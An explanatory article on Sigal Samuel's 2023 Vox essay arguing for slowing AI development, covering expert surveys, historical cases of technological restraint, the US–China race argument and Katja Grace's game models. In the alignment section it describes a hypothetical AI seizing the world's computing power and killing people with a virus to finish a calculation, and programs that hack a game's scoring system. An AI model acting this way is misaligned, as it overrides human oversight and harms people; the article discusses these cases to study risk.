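# Sigal Samuel's "The case for slowing down AI" (Vox, March 2023)

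## What did the essay argue, and how was it received?

In March 2023 the American news site Vox published Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI*, an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Samuel argued that society can and should do this, and most of her essay addresses three common objections to trying. The proposal had few public advocates at the time. Samuel called it "practically taboo within the tech industry", where companies were competing to release chatbots first.

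Samuel wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox about large global problems and possible solutions to them. Her Aspen Ideas speaker biography, *Sigal Samuel*, says she writes mainly about the future of consciousness and the ethics of advances in AI and neuroscience. Before Vox she was the religion editor at The Atlantic. *Kelsey Piper*, a colleague's Vox author page, calls Future Perfect "effective-altruism-inspired". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members count advanced AI among the gravest risks to humanity. According to *Bryan Walsh*, the Vox page of the section's editor, foundations and individual donors pay for part of its work, but fundraising plays no part in editorial decisions. Two of Samuel's chief sources, Katja Grace and Ajeya Cotra, come from the community of AI safety researchers that grew up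 alongside effective altruism.

The essay opens with a slip of the tongue by one of Microsoft's top executives, who told reporters on 10 February 2023 that computers need to be accountable to machines. He corrected himself to "people", and people in the room laughed. Three days earlier, Microsoft had launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon unsettled its first users with eerie conversations, and Google and the Chinese company Baidu hurried to release rivals. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that could respond to images as well as text. The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I’m an AI researcher* cites a report that a senior Microsoft executive spoke that month of "very, very high" pressure from the company's chief executive to get such models to customers fast.

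The essay was almost certainly published on 20 March 2023. Daily-Dose's *20 March, 2023* (2023), a news digest, preserves Vox's contents page from that Monday, with Samuel's essay live and the next article in the series "coming Tuesday". HOLO's short notice, *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023), has the same date. The link-sharing site Upcarta gives 13 March, but that cannot be right for the finished text, because Samuel discusses GPT-4 as already released, and it came out after that date.

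Samuel's essay ran in The Highlight, Vox's section for long features, in an issue called "Against doomerism" that set out to counter pessimism about the world. An essay about human extinction was an odd fit, but Walsh listed "our chances of stopping runaway AI" among the reasons for hope in the issue's announcement, *Vox’s March Highlight Issue Is a Package Examining Doomerism* (2023). The issue's theme partly explains the essay's tone. Samuel treats catastrophe as a serious possibility, but one that people can still prevent.

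### The argument

Samuel argues that no one has made catastrophic AI yet, whereas the nuclear bomb and the genetic tools that could make a pathogen more dangerous already exist and can't be uninvented. Some of the researchers who fear catastrophic AI most are nevertheless building ever stronger systems, because they believe they must study advanced AI to learn how it fails. Samuel offers an alternative: "We could just ... not build the doom machine." In the next line she falls back to a more moderate proposal, slowing progress down, which the rest of the essay defends.

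Samuel is worried about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want and not merely what they specified. In her example, a very capable system is asked to calculate the number of atoms in the universe and tries to obtain all the computing power on Earth to improve the calculation. Because people are in the way, it releases an engineered virus that kills them but leaves the infrastructure intact, and then completes the calculation. It does this without any malice toward humans. The scenario assumes a system that pursues one goal without limit and has the means to act on it in the world, and Samuel concedes that it sounds far-fetched. She adds that experts have documented more than 60 smaller cases of the same kind, such as programs that got a high score in a video game by hacking the scoring system.

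AI researchers took the underlying argument seriously but disagreed about its urgency. AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, put a similar argument to machine-learning researchers in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey used the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also compares the problem to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. About 82% of respondents called it at least a moderately important problem, but 40% thought working on it was currently less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27% thought it was more valuable.

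Samuel then applies the same idea to harms AI was already causing. Amazon's hiring algorithm detected words in résumés associated with women, such as "Wellesley College", and ended up rejecting women. It found applicants who resembled the people Amazon had usually preferred, though the company presumably wanted the best applicants. Samuel sees this as the alignment problem "writ small" and uses it to bring together two groups that often disagree, those who worry about future catastrophe and those who worry about present bias. The comparison explains the problem better than it supports slowing AI down. A company can repair or withdraw a biased hiring tool without anyone slowing work on the largest models, and slowing that work would leave existing hiring tools in place. In her account, both cases involve a shortage of technical knowledge and regulation, which more time would help to fix.

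Samuel answers three objections to slowing down AI. The first is that technological progress is inevitable. She replies that societies have often declined to build profitable technologies or have tightly restricted them. The second is that the United States would lose an arms race with China. She doubts that the contest is a simple race, and argues that even if it were, racing at the expense of safety could be a mistake. The third is that researchers need advanced AI before they can make it safe. She answers that the models of 2023 were already advanced enough, and poorly enough understood, to keep safety researchers busy. She ends by preferring gradual improvement over 20 years to either an immediate sprint or a long pause followed by a sprint.

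### The survey behind "nearly half"

Samuel cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey to show that the fear of extinction is not a fringe view. She correctly reports that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed saw a 10 percent or greater chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI, with human extinction given as an example. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

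Samuel leaves out that the AI Impacts question asked people to assume "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Their answers therefore concern a technology far beyond ChatGPT and don't estimate the chance that anyone will build it.

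Opinion was also more divided than "nearly half" suggests. While 48 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, 25 percent gave it no chance, and the median answer was 5 percent. Grace (2023) published every answer side by side in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* twelve days before Samuel's essay came out. On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined 50 percent chance and the two bad ones 31 percent. A reader could conclude from the same results that most experts expected AI to turn out well, though few people would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction from any other technology.

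Five in six of the researchers contacted for the survey never replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a case consistent with this from the survey's next round, in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

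Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that the invitations did not mention risk and that low response rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. Her best evidence comes from the 2023 results, in which the median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the median. It is weaker evidence about Samuel's figure, which is the share of respondents above a threshold and comes from an earlier, smaller sample. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and that a few other people don't respond because of their opinions, but she thinks both groups are small.

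Later rounds of the survey found continued concern, though the figure Samuel cited fell. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool from two publication venues to six and heard from 2,778 researchers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes a passage of the study reporting that, on the question Samuel had used, 38% gave at least a 10 percent chance to the worst outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, repeats the 38% figure with the 10 percent threshold. Because the pool changed, the fall from 48% does not show that researchers had become less worried. The newest round surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and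 sooner than we thought".

These surveys all measure what researchers expect, but whether researchers want a slowdown is closer to Samuel's thesis. Sandle (November 2026) reported, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Any taboo Samuel met in 2023 no longer holds among the researchers in that sample.

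### What came from Katja Grace, and what from interviews

Samuel's essay draws on Grace for more than the survey. On 22 December 2022, three months before it appeared, Grace (2022) argued at length in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that fellow safety researchers were dismissing the idea too quickly. Samuel uses Grace's first heading, "Averting doom by not building the doom machine", early on but does not name her until the first objection, where she starts quoting her at length. Most of Samuel's historical examples are on Grace's list, including the long halt to human trials of strep A vaccines, the moratorium that geneticists organised on their own research, and the near-absence of human cloning. Grace also tells the story of the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep nuclear research out of German hands, and connects it to the same proposal for journals that would certify results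 without printing them.

Two of the China arguments also come from Grace. The first is that safety work by one side partly protects the other, so a careful competitor can bring a reckless one "half way to full safety". This reads as a general observation in Samuel's essay, but Grace offers it as the result of one model with numbers she made up for illustration. The second is that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect agreement.

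Grace claimed much less than Samuel did. She wrote that she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, only that the first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and that the idea deserved thought before anyone dismissed it. Near the end, she wrote that she "could go either way" on near-term efforts to slow AI, with a tentative yes. She thought there were plausible arguments that fast progress now might be safer, because it would make later progress smoother or leave more time to study advanced systems, but she found no decisive analysis on either side. Samuel concluded that there is "good reason to think" slowing AI "would be a very good idea", and according to her article's subtitle, it could be the best thing we ever do for humanity. Genre explains some of the difference, since a magazine feature needs a thesis, but readers who know Grace only through Samuel's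 quotations will think she was more certain than she was.

Samuel's own interviews add most on the pace of change and on China. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, told her that she would ideally halt work on more powerful AI for five to ten years, let society adjust and safety research catch up, allow a small step forward, and then wait again. The essay's closing preference for gradual progress also comes from Cotra, as does the comparison to flattening the curve of Covid-19 infections. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding said that the Chinese government's desire for controllable technology might lead it to move more slowly than the United States. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected to the word "race" because AI is a wide range of technologies with many uses and no single finish line.

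The main opponent of a slowdown quoted in the essay is a Microsoft executive, whom Samuel does not name. At the February meeting with reporters, Samuel asked him whether the United States should slow down, and he replied that he did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would do the same. She quotes no one in China and no developer defending the third objection. The people she interviewed at any length broadly agreed with her, so the objections appear in her words rather than those of the people who hold them.

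### Reception

The essay drew few direct responses, and most were brief. The day it appeared, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called it "an excellent piece" in a Twitter post preserved on Upcarta, and praised it for answering the arguments of "pro-AI industry propagandists". CSET, Toner's research centre, posted a note that Vox had quoted her. *The Doomers are loud but often wrong*, a Daily Kos round-up of good news, welcomed the whole "Against doomerism" issue.

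Timing probably affected the essay's reception. Two days after it came out, an open letter called for a moratorium on the most powerful AI systems, and public debate centered on the letter. The two quickly became linked. For example, an online effective altruism group assigned Samuel's essay as the reading for an *EA Anywhere Discussion*, an event for beginners. The announcement, which drew no comments, opened with the news that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers had signed the letter.

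The closest thing to a rebuttal came from a reader on the MalwareTips forum, where a member had reposted the full text. He liked the article and shared Samuel's impatience with talk of an arms race, but he agreed with the other two objections to slowing AI down that she disputed. He wrote "never a truer word spoken" of the claim that progress is inevitable, and he thought everyone else might as well try to keep up, since teenagers were already building AI models at school. A second reader wanted AI under control but expected nobody to act until something bad had happened, when it would be too late.

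## Do its historical examples show that a technology can be held back?

The first objection is that technological progress is inevitable. Samuel often heard it from technologists in Silicon Valley, in the form "If we don't build it, someone else will". She calls it a myth and gives historical examples against it.

Grace quotes a more careful version of the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no dates, so someone could accept it and still believe that people can delay a technology by 30 years, and a slowdown requires only delay. Grace suspects that many people in AI safety miss this and treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all.

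Samuel's examples therefore don't have to be technologies that humanity has given up for good, but they do have to meet three conditions. Someone must have had a strong incentive to pursue the technology, because leaving something useless unbuilt takes no restraint. People must have held back on purpose, out of concern about safety or ethics. And the delay must have lasted long enough to matter. Penicillin, which Grace also discusses, fails the second condition because nobody chose to delay it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Those eleven years do suggest that economic forces are weaker than the objection assumes.

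### Strep A vaccines

Samuel's first example is a quotation from Grace, who wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Strep A is the bacterium that causes strep throat, and without treatment it can lead to rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart. The delay was real, but the FDA's own records contradict the claim that it banned trials.

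The trouble began with a small trial in Boston between 1965 and 1967 (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines*, 2023). Researchers gave repeated injections of a partly purified strep protein to 21 healthy children, all siblings of rheumatic fever patients. Two developed definite rheumatic fever and a third probably had it. The trial had no control group. All three children had caught strep before they fell ill, according to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a World Health Organization roadmap, so the vaccine may not have caused their illness.

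In January 1979 the FDA issued a rule against strep A material in a group of older bacterial products. Manufacturers sold these mixtures for colds, asthma and arthritis, but could not give the agency's advisers clinical data showing that they were safe or effective. The advisers clearly distinguished these products from the purified strep vaccines that researchers were then testing in controlled human studies. FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) states that the rule was "never intended to apply" to the development of adequately tested vaccines, but that people had thought it did. The agency repealed the rule partly for that reason, and the repeal took effect on 2 June 2006.

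By then a human trial had already taken place. *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Recombinant Multivalent Group A Streptococcal Vaccine* (Kotloff, Corretti and colleagues, August 2004) reported a test in 28 adults recruited between October 1999 and February 2003, according to Infection Control Today. Asturias and colleagues list the FDA as the trial's regulator. AP called the trial the first human test of such a vaccine in almost 30 years. If that is right, the gap in testing began before the 1979 rule, and lingering fear from earlier failures probably explains part of it.

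Even vaccine researchers make Grace's mistake. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, for instance, describes the rule as a ban on research in human subjects that lasted two and a half decades. The rule's wording encouraged this reading. Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* that it excluded "Group A streptococcus organisms or their derivatives" from vaccines, and they call the harm to later research unintentional. Morrison (2026), in *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine*, says that researchers and funders treated a narrow rule as a blanket moratorium because they couldn't tell where its limits were.

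The incentive to make the vaccine was also weak. Most strep A deaths occur in poorer countries, which makes the vaccine unattractive to manufacturers despite its value to humanity. Morrison, who campaigns for faster clinical trials, puts annual funding for strep A research at about $14 million, compared with $1.5 billion for HIV/AIDS. Twenty years after the repeal, no strep A vaccine was in the large final trials before approval.

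The example meets only one of the three conditions, a long delay. It counts against the strongest form of the inevitability claim, since an unclear rule and a lack of money were enough to hold up a useful technology for decades. But it shows that delay can happen without anyone choosing it, whereas Samuel wants people to choose to slow AI down. It is closer to a warning for anyone drafting rules on AI, because the 1979 rule held back the careful research that the FDA's advisers wanted to continue.

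### Recombinant DNA

Scientists did choose to pause recombinant DNA research. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms, and by 1973 researchers had a method that worked for any two organisms. Many biologists were excited, but some feared that the research could create new diseases, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford had already abandoned a plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into the gut bacterium E. coli. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments voluntarily. Some disagreed, but everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study Grace wrote years before her essay on slowing AI.

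The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast, Cobb recounts in *Money and murder* (2025). They ended the moratorium, recommended stricter safety precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and listed a few experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

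The NIH soon relaxed the rules. It released revised guidelines in January 1979, and a year later it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

The incentives were strong from the start, because biologists could answer questions that had been out of reach and there was money to be made. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Recombinant DNA therefore meets the first two conditions easily, but it is weaker on the third, since a seven-month halt to some experiments is a short delay. Still, scientists stopped briefly, agreed on precautions,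 went on more slowly, and loosened the precautions as they learned more, which is close to what Samuel recommends for AI.

The restrictions could be loosened because the feared dangers turned out to be, in Grace's words, "close to non-existent". The episode therefore didn't test whether biologists would have stayed away from the field for ten years if the evidence had been alarming or had remained unclear. Grace doubted that we can learn much about this from the episode, because a complete halt would have been a far greater sacrifice. She also noted that many of the scientists wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation, both of which would have made a longer halt less likely.

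In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. That approach worked in a small field where one public agency funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Samuel notes that the most prominent AI research has moved from universities to private companies, which don't depend on such grants.

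### Cloning, gene editing and modified crops

Human cloning and the genetic modification of humans may be the most impressive examples on Grace's list, because many countries have held back. She wrote in December 2022 that, to her knowledge, countries had barely pursued either one, even though doing so would make them more competitive and they had not explicitly agreed to abstain. The best-known breach came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR when they were embryos. China imprisoned him for it, even though the country might have gained from ignoring the norm.

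The incentive is harder to judge than Grace suggests. A government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, and few voters or customers were asking for it. Grace's project AI Impacts has since begun to collect such cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case not yet investigated. Past restraint also doesn't guarantee future restraint, because a norm that rests mainly on disapproval can weaken quickly once respected scientists start to question it, as happened with research on cooling the planet.

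Grace's list also includes gene drives, which are genes engineered to spread through a wild population, and genetically modified food. Genetically modified food is a weaker precedent because AI Impacts counts it as a possible case of restraint only in some countries. One country's refusal to grow modified crops doesn't stop other countries from developing them.

### Szilard's secrecy

Samuel's last example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. After nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, he tried to persuade other physicists to withhold their results so that they wouldn't help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Scientists' careers depended on publishing first, so some sent papers to journals to establish their claim to a finding and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard also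 suggested paying scientists who temporarily gave up credit, though Grace isn't sure anyone did this.

The campaign partly succeeded, but it ended when Szilard, fearing a German bomb, wrote to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein to urge him to start an American nuclear programme. That became the Manhattan Project, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. Samuel tells this part of the story too, and it supports the objection better than it supports her reply. Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from one government, and once he thought that government might build it anyway, he helped to start the programme that built it first. His campaign does show that competing scientists can agree to hold back results for a while, which bears on Samuel's proposal to restrict some AI publications.

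### The later case studies

AI Impacts published more careful evidence soon after Samuel's essay, starting with geoengineering on 30 March 2023. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases where concern about harm to others outweighed a large incentive. He investigated three cases, and the project roughly estimates the value at stake.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Key dates |
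|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | First proposal in 1974, end of the research taboo in 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Cancelled US plant in 1964, Italian referendum in 1987, German phase-out decision in 2011 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | US law creating review boards in 1974 |

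Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Until 2006 climate scientists avoided the subject, publishing one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing over 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked. Scientists had tried to start two since 2010, but neither went ahead, largely because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering and environmental groups campaigned against particular tests. Opponents objected to experiments because nobody had shown the method to be safe, which nobody could do without experiments.

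Restrictions on building nuclear plants also slowed companies in learning how to build them cheaply and safely. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the cost of new plants at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer new designs. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

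Challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes much of the caution to lopsided incentives, since people blame a review board for approving a study that goes wrong but rarely for refusing one that would have saved lives.

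All three cases involve deliberate restraint that lasted for decades, so they are better evidence than most of Samuel's own examples. AI Impacts' main doubt is about the incentives, because the value to society was enormous but it's unclear how much of it any one decision-maker could have captured. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits the public rather than the company that builds the plant, and Pfizer and Moderna might have sold few extra doses by finishing two months earlier. AI Impacts can't tell whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, the cases are much weaker evidence that people can resist a very profitable technology. Still, switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments do spend money to improve public health.

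### How AI differs

AI Impacts thinks developers will probably find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and points to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Samuel cites an estimate that generative AI alone could be worth more than $100 billion a year by the end of the decade. Grace replies that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, however profitable it looks. That is true, but it restrains only developers who believe their own system is that dangerous.

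AI is also harder to hold back because the field was already established. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research when the technique was only a few years old, and the taboo on geoengineering held while hardly anyone worked on it. By 2023 AI had a large body of research and many people who had built their careers on it, and asking them to stop is much harder than discouraging newcomers from starting.

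Whether outsiders could detect a violation depends on how developers build powerful AI. A nuclear plant is obvious from early in its construction, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a new model may look just like one updating a search engine. The need for computing power makes detection easier. Samuel reports that large AI experiments already required more than 300,000 times as much computing power as a decade earlier, which limits the number of organisations able to run them. If that remains so, nuclear power would be a useful precedent because governments could track the equipment, but it would be a poor one if advanced AI becomes possible with small amounts of ordinary hardware.

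The most serious difference is how much harm a single violation could do. The risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce roughly twice as much waste as one. The norm against editing human embryos could survive He's experiment because the direct harm was limited to a few children. One sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, and AI Impacts thinks that in that case even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would be inadequate. Grace made a similar point in her study of Asilomar, where she imagined a dangerous organism escaping from a laboratory about once a month and precautions that halve the risk. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month.

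## Does it answer the fear of losing a race with China?

Even if people can hold back a technology, a country that does so alone may let a rival get ahead. The Microsoft executive whom Samuel questioned worried about this. He told her that Americans should first ask, "if the US slows down, do we believe China will slow down as well?" He did not believe it would, and he wanted the United States to view the contest much as it had viewed its competition with Russia during the Cold War.

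Samuel finds the concern understandable, because if AI is going to transform the world, it matters who leads. China's military and technology sectors are closely connected, and its government commits serious human rights abuses, some with the help of facial recognition.

Others have since made a stronger case than the executive did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences until it can easily disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, a country that stops developing AI for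 a year could permanently lose its independence.

### Is there a finish line?

Samuel replies that the story of a race is too simple, though it had become popular. She found about 248,000 Google results for "AI arms race", compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. She compares AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology, and cites an earlier remark by Toner that it would be strange to ask who will "get electricity first". Toner thinks the important questions are who puts the technology to widespread use, and how. Samuel concludes that people should care about the norms each country adopts for AI as well as about speed.

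The comparison with electricity describes most uses of AI well. A hospital in Shanghai that reads scans with AI takes nothing away from one in Boston. But the comparison fits poorly with Samuel's reason for slowing down, which is that a single very capable system could kill everyone. Such a technology is not much like electricity, and building the first such system would be something like a finish line. Samuel could answer that nobody wins by building a system nobody can control. That is a better reply than the comparison, and it would hold even if the race were real.

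In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a country would dominate the world by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A single advance may not be enough, so the leader might have to be many steps ahead, and such a lead is hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and keeping out the most capable states takes level five. A desperate rival could also sabotage data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead might grow, but the chance that no human stayed in control would grow too.

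Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of this as conclusive. But if they are right about copying and theft, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too, because China would have less to copy, though it would also have more time to catch up.

### Would China go slower?

Ding, who thought China might move more slowly than the United States, also told Samuel that it might be wrong to picture China pushing ahead "without any regulations." China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, weeks after the essay. *AI 8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, a newsletter from that month, said the rules would be "huge barriers to development" if China enforced them even a little.

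The final rules, in force since August 2023, were milder. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Ding was right that China would regulate, and arguably it did so sooner than the United States. But these rules mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public. They don't limit the capabilities of the models companies train, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a slower pace.

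Some scholars go further than Ding and deny that China is racing at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies seeking policies that favour them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments in a real race would invest far more in the most advanced systems, stop researchers from moving between countries, and keep companies from publishing their models for anyone to download.

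Some evidence suggests that China may be racing. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had made AGI the company's primary objective. A secret government programme would also leave few public traces. Even if China isn't racing toward superintelligence, it might refuse to slow down its AI companies because it wants their products for ordinary economic reasons. The scholars' evidence that China may not be racing suggests that an American slowdown would be less risky, but it doesn't show that China would slow down too.

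Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it believes the United States is racing, so American policymakers could create the rival they fear.

### When does racing pay?

Samuel also argues that racing could be a mistake even against a rival that is racing. She takes this argument from Grace, who used simple games to show that whether to race depends on how dangerous AI is.

Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, the other loses 10 units. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. Grace then adds a chance, *p*, that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. One player's average results are as follows.

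| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

A lone builder loses 1 by building, then gains 10 if the world survives or loses 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 whether the rival wins or catastrophe strikes.

If *p* is below 0.45, building is always the better choice, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 0.9, holding back is always better. In between, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace's own example uses a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Players get 0 each if both hold back and −6 each if both build, while one who builds alone gets −1. With these same incentives, two players will hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't.

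Grace made up the payoffs behind these thresholds, as she points out, so the thresholds don't show how dangerous AI would have to be in reality. Human extinction would surely be worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as a loss of 200 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45 percent to about 4 percent, slightly below the 5 percent chance that the median researcher gave to an extremely bad outcome in the 2022 survey. A researcher with that median estimate would then no longer want to build AI unless someone else was building it.

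The upper threshold would stay at 90 percent no matter how bad extinction is. If the rival is certain to build, everyone already faces the catastrophe, and holding back only adds the risk of defeat. This is the simplest form of the Microsoft executive's argument, and it is correct within this game.

But the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose extinction has a payoff of −200 and each project carries an independent 5 percent risk of causing it, so that two projects together carry a risk of 9.75 percent. If the rival builds, the average payoff is −19.5 for holding back and −20.5 for building, so holding back is slightly better. These numbers are as invented as Grace's, but they show that the argument for racing depends on whether one more hurried project makes the world noticeably less safe, which people who talk about a race rarely discuss.

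The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If American leaders put the risk at 50 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 5 percent, the Americans would prefer mutual restraint, but the Chinese would still have strong reason to build. Persuading the Chinese that the risk is real could then matter more than any offer.

### Could either side propose a slowdown?

Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown. The argument works equally well with the countries reversed. The executive's doubt doesn't count against it, since he denied only that China would slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". He didn't consider what China might do in return for an American promise to slow down.

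Whether such a promise would hold depends on the danger. In the middle range of danger in Grace's game, a player loses by cheating, so a believable promise is enough. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by secretly building after the other has stopped, so the agreement needs inspections. Samuel suggests exchanges between technical experts, confidence-building measures and formal treaties, and notes that countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons far better than many people once feared. Grace adds that countries sometimes hold back without any agreement, as most have with human cloning. A slowdown agreed between two countries would not cover the others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of those programmes could have afforded to train the largest models.

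### Safety that helps a rival

Samuel also quotes Grace's claim that a careful country can get a reckless rival halfway to full safety, and that this outweighs the lost chance of winning. The claim comes from one example in a more detailed model. Each player divides its effort between safety and making AI more capable. The more effort a player puts into capability relative to its rival, the more likely it is to build AGI first. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's, called the safety spillover.

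Grace chose an example that seems to favor racing. Without safety work, AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival devotes nothing to safety and would handle victory somewhat worse. A player who also devotes nothing to safety has an even chance of winning, while one who devotes everything to it has no chance. She also assumes that half of any safety work carries over to the rival.

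The best choice in the model is still to spend everything on safety. If both players race, someone wins with AI that nobody has made safe. If one gives up the race, the rival wins, but with AI that is half as safe as it could be. Grace thinks this outcome is better even for the loser, because the added safety is worth more than winning would have been.

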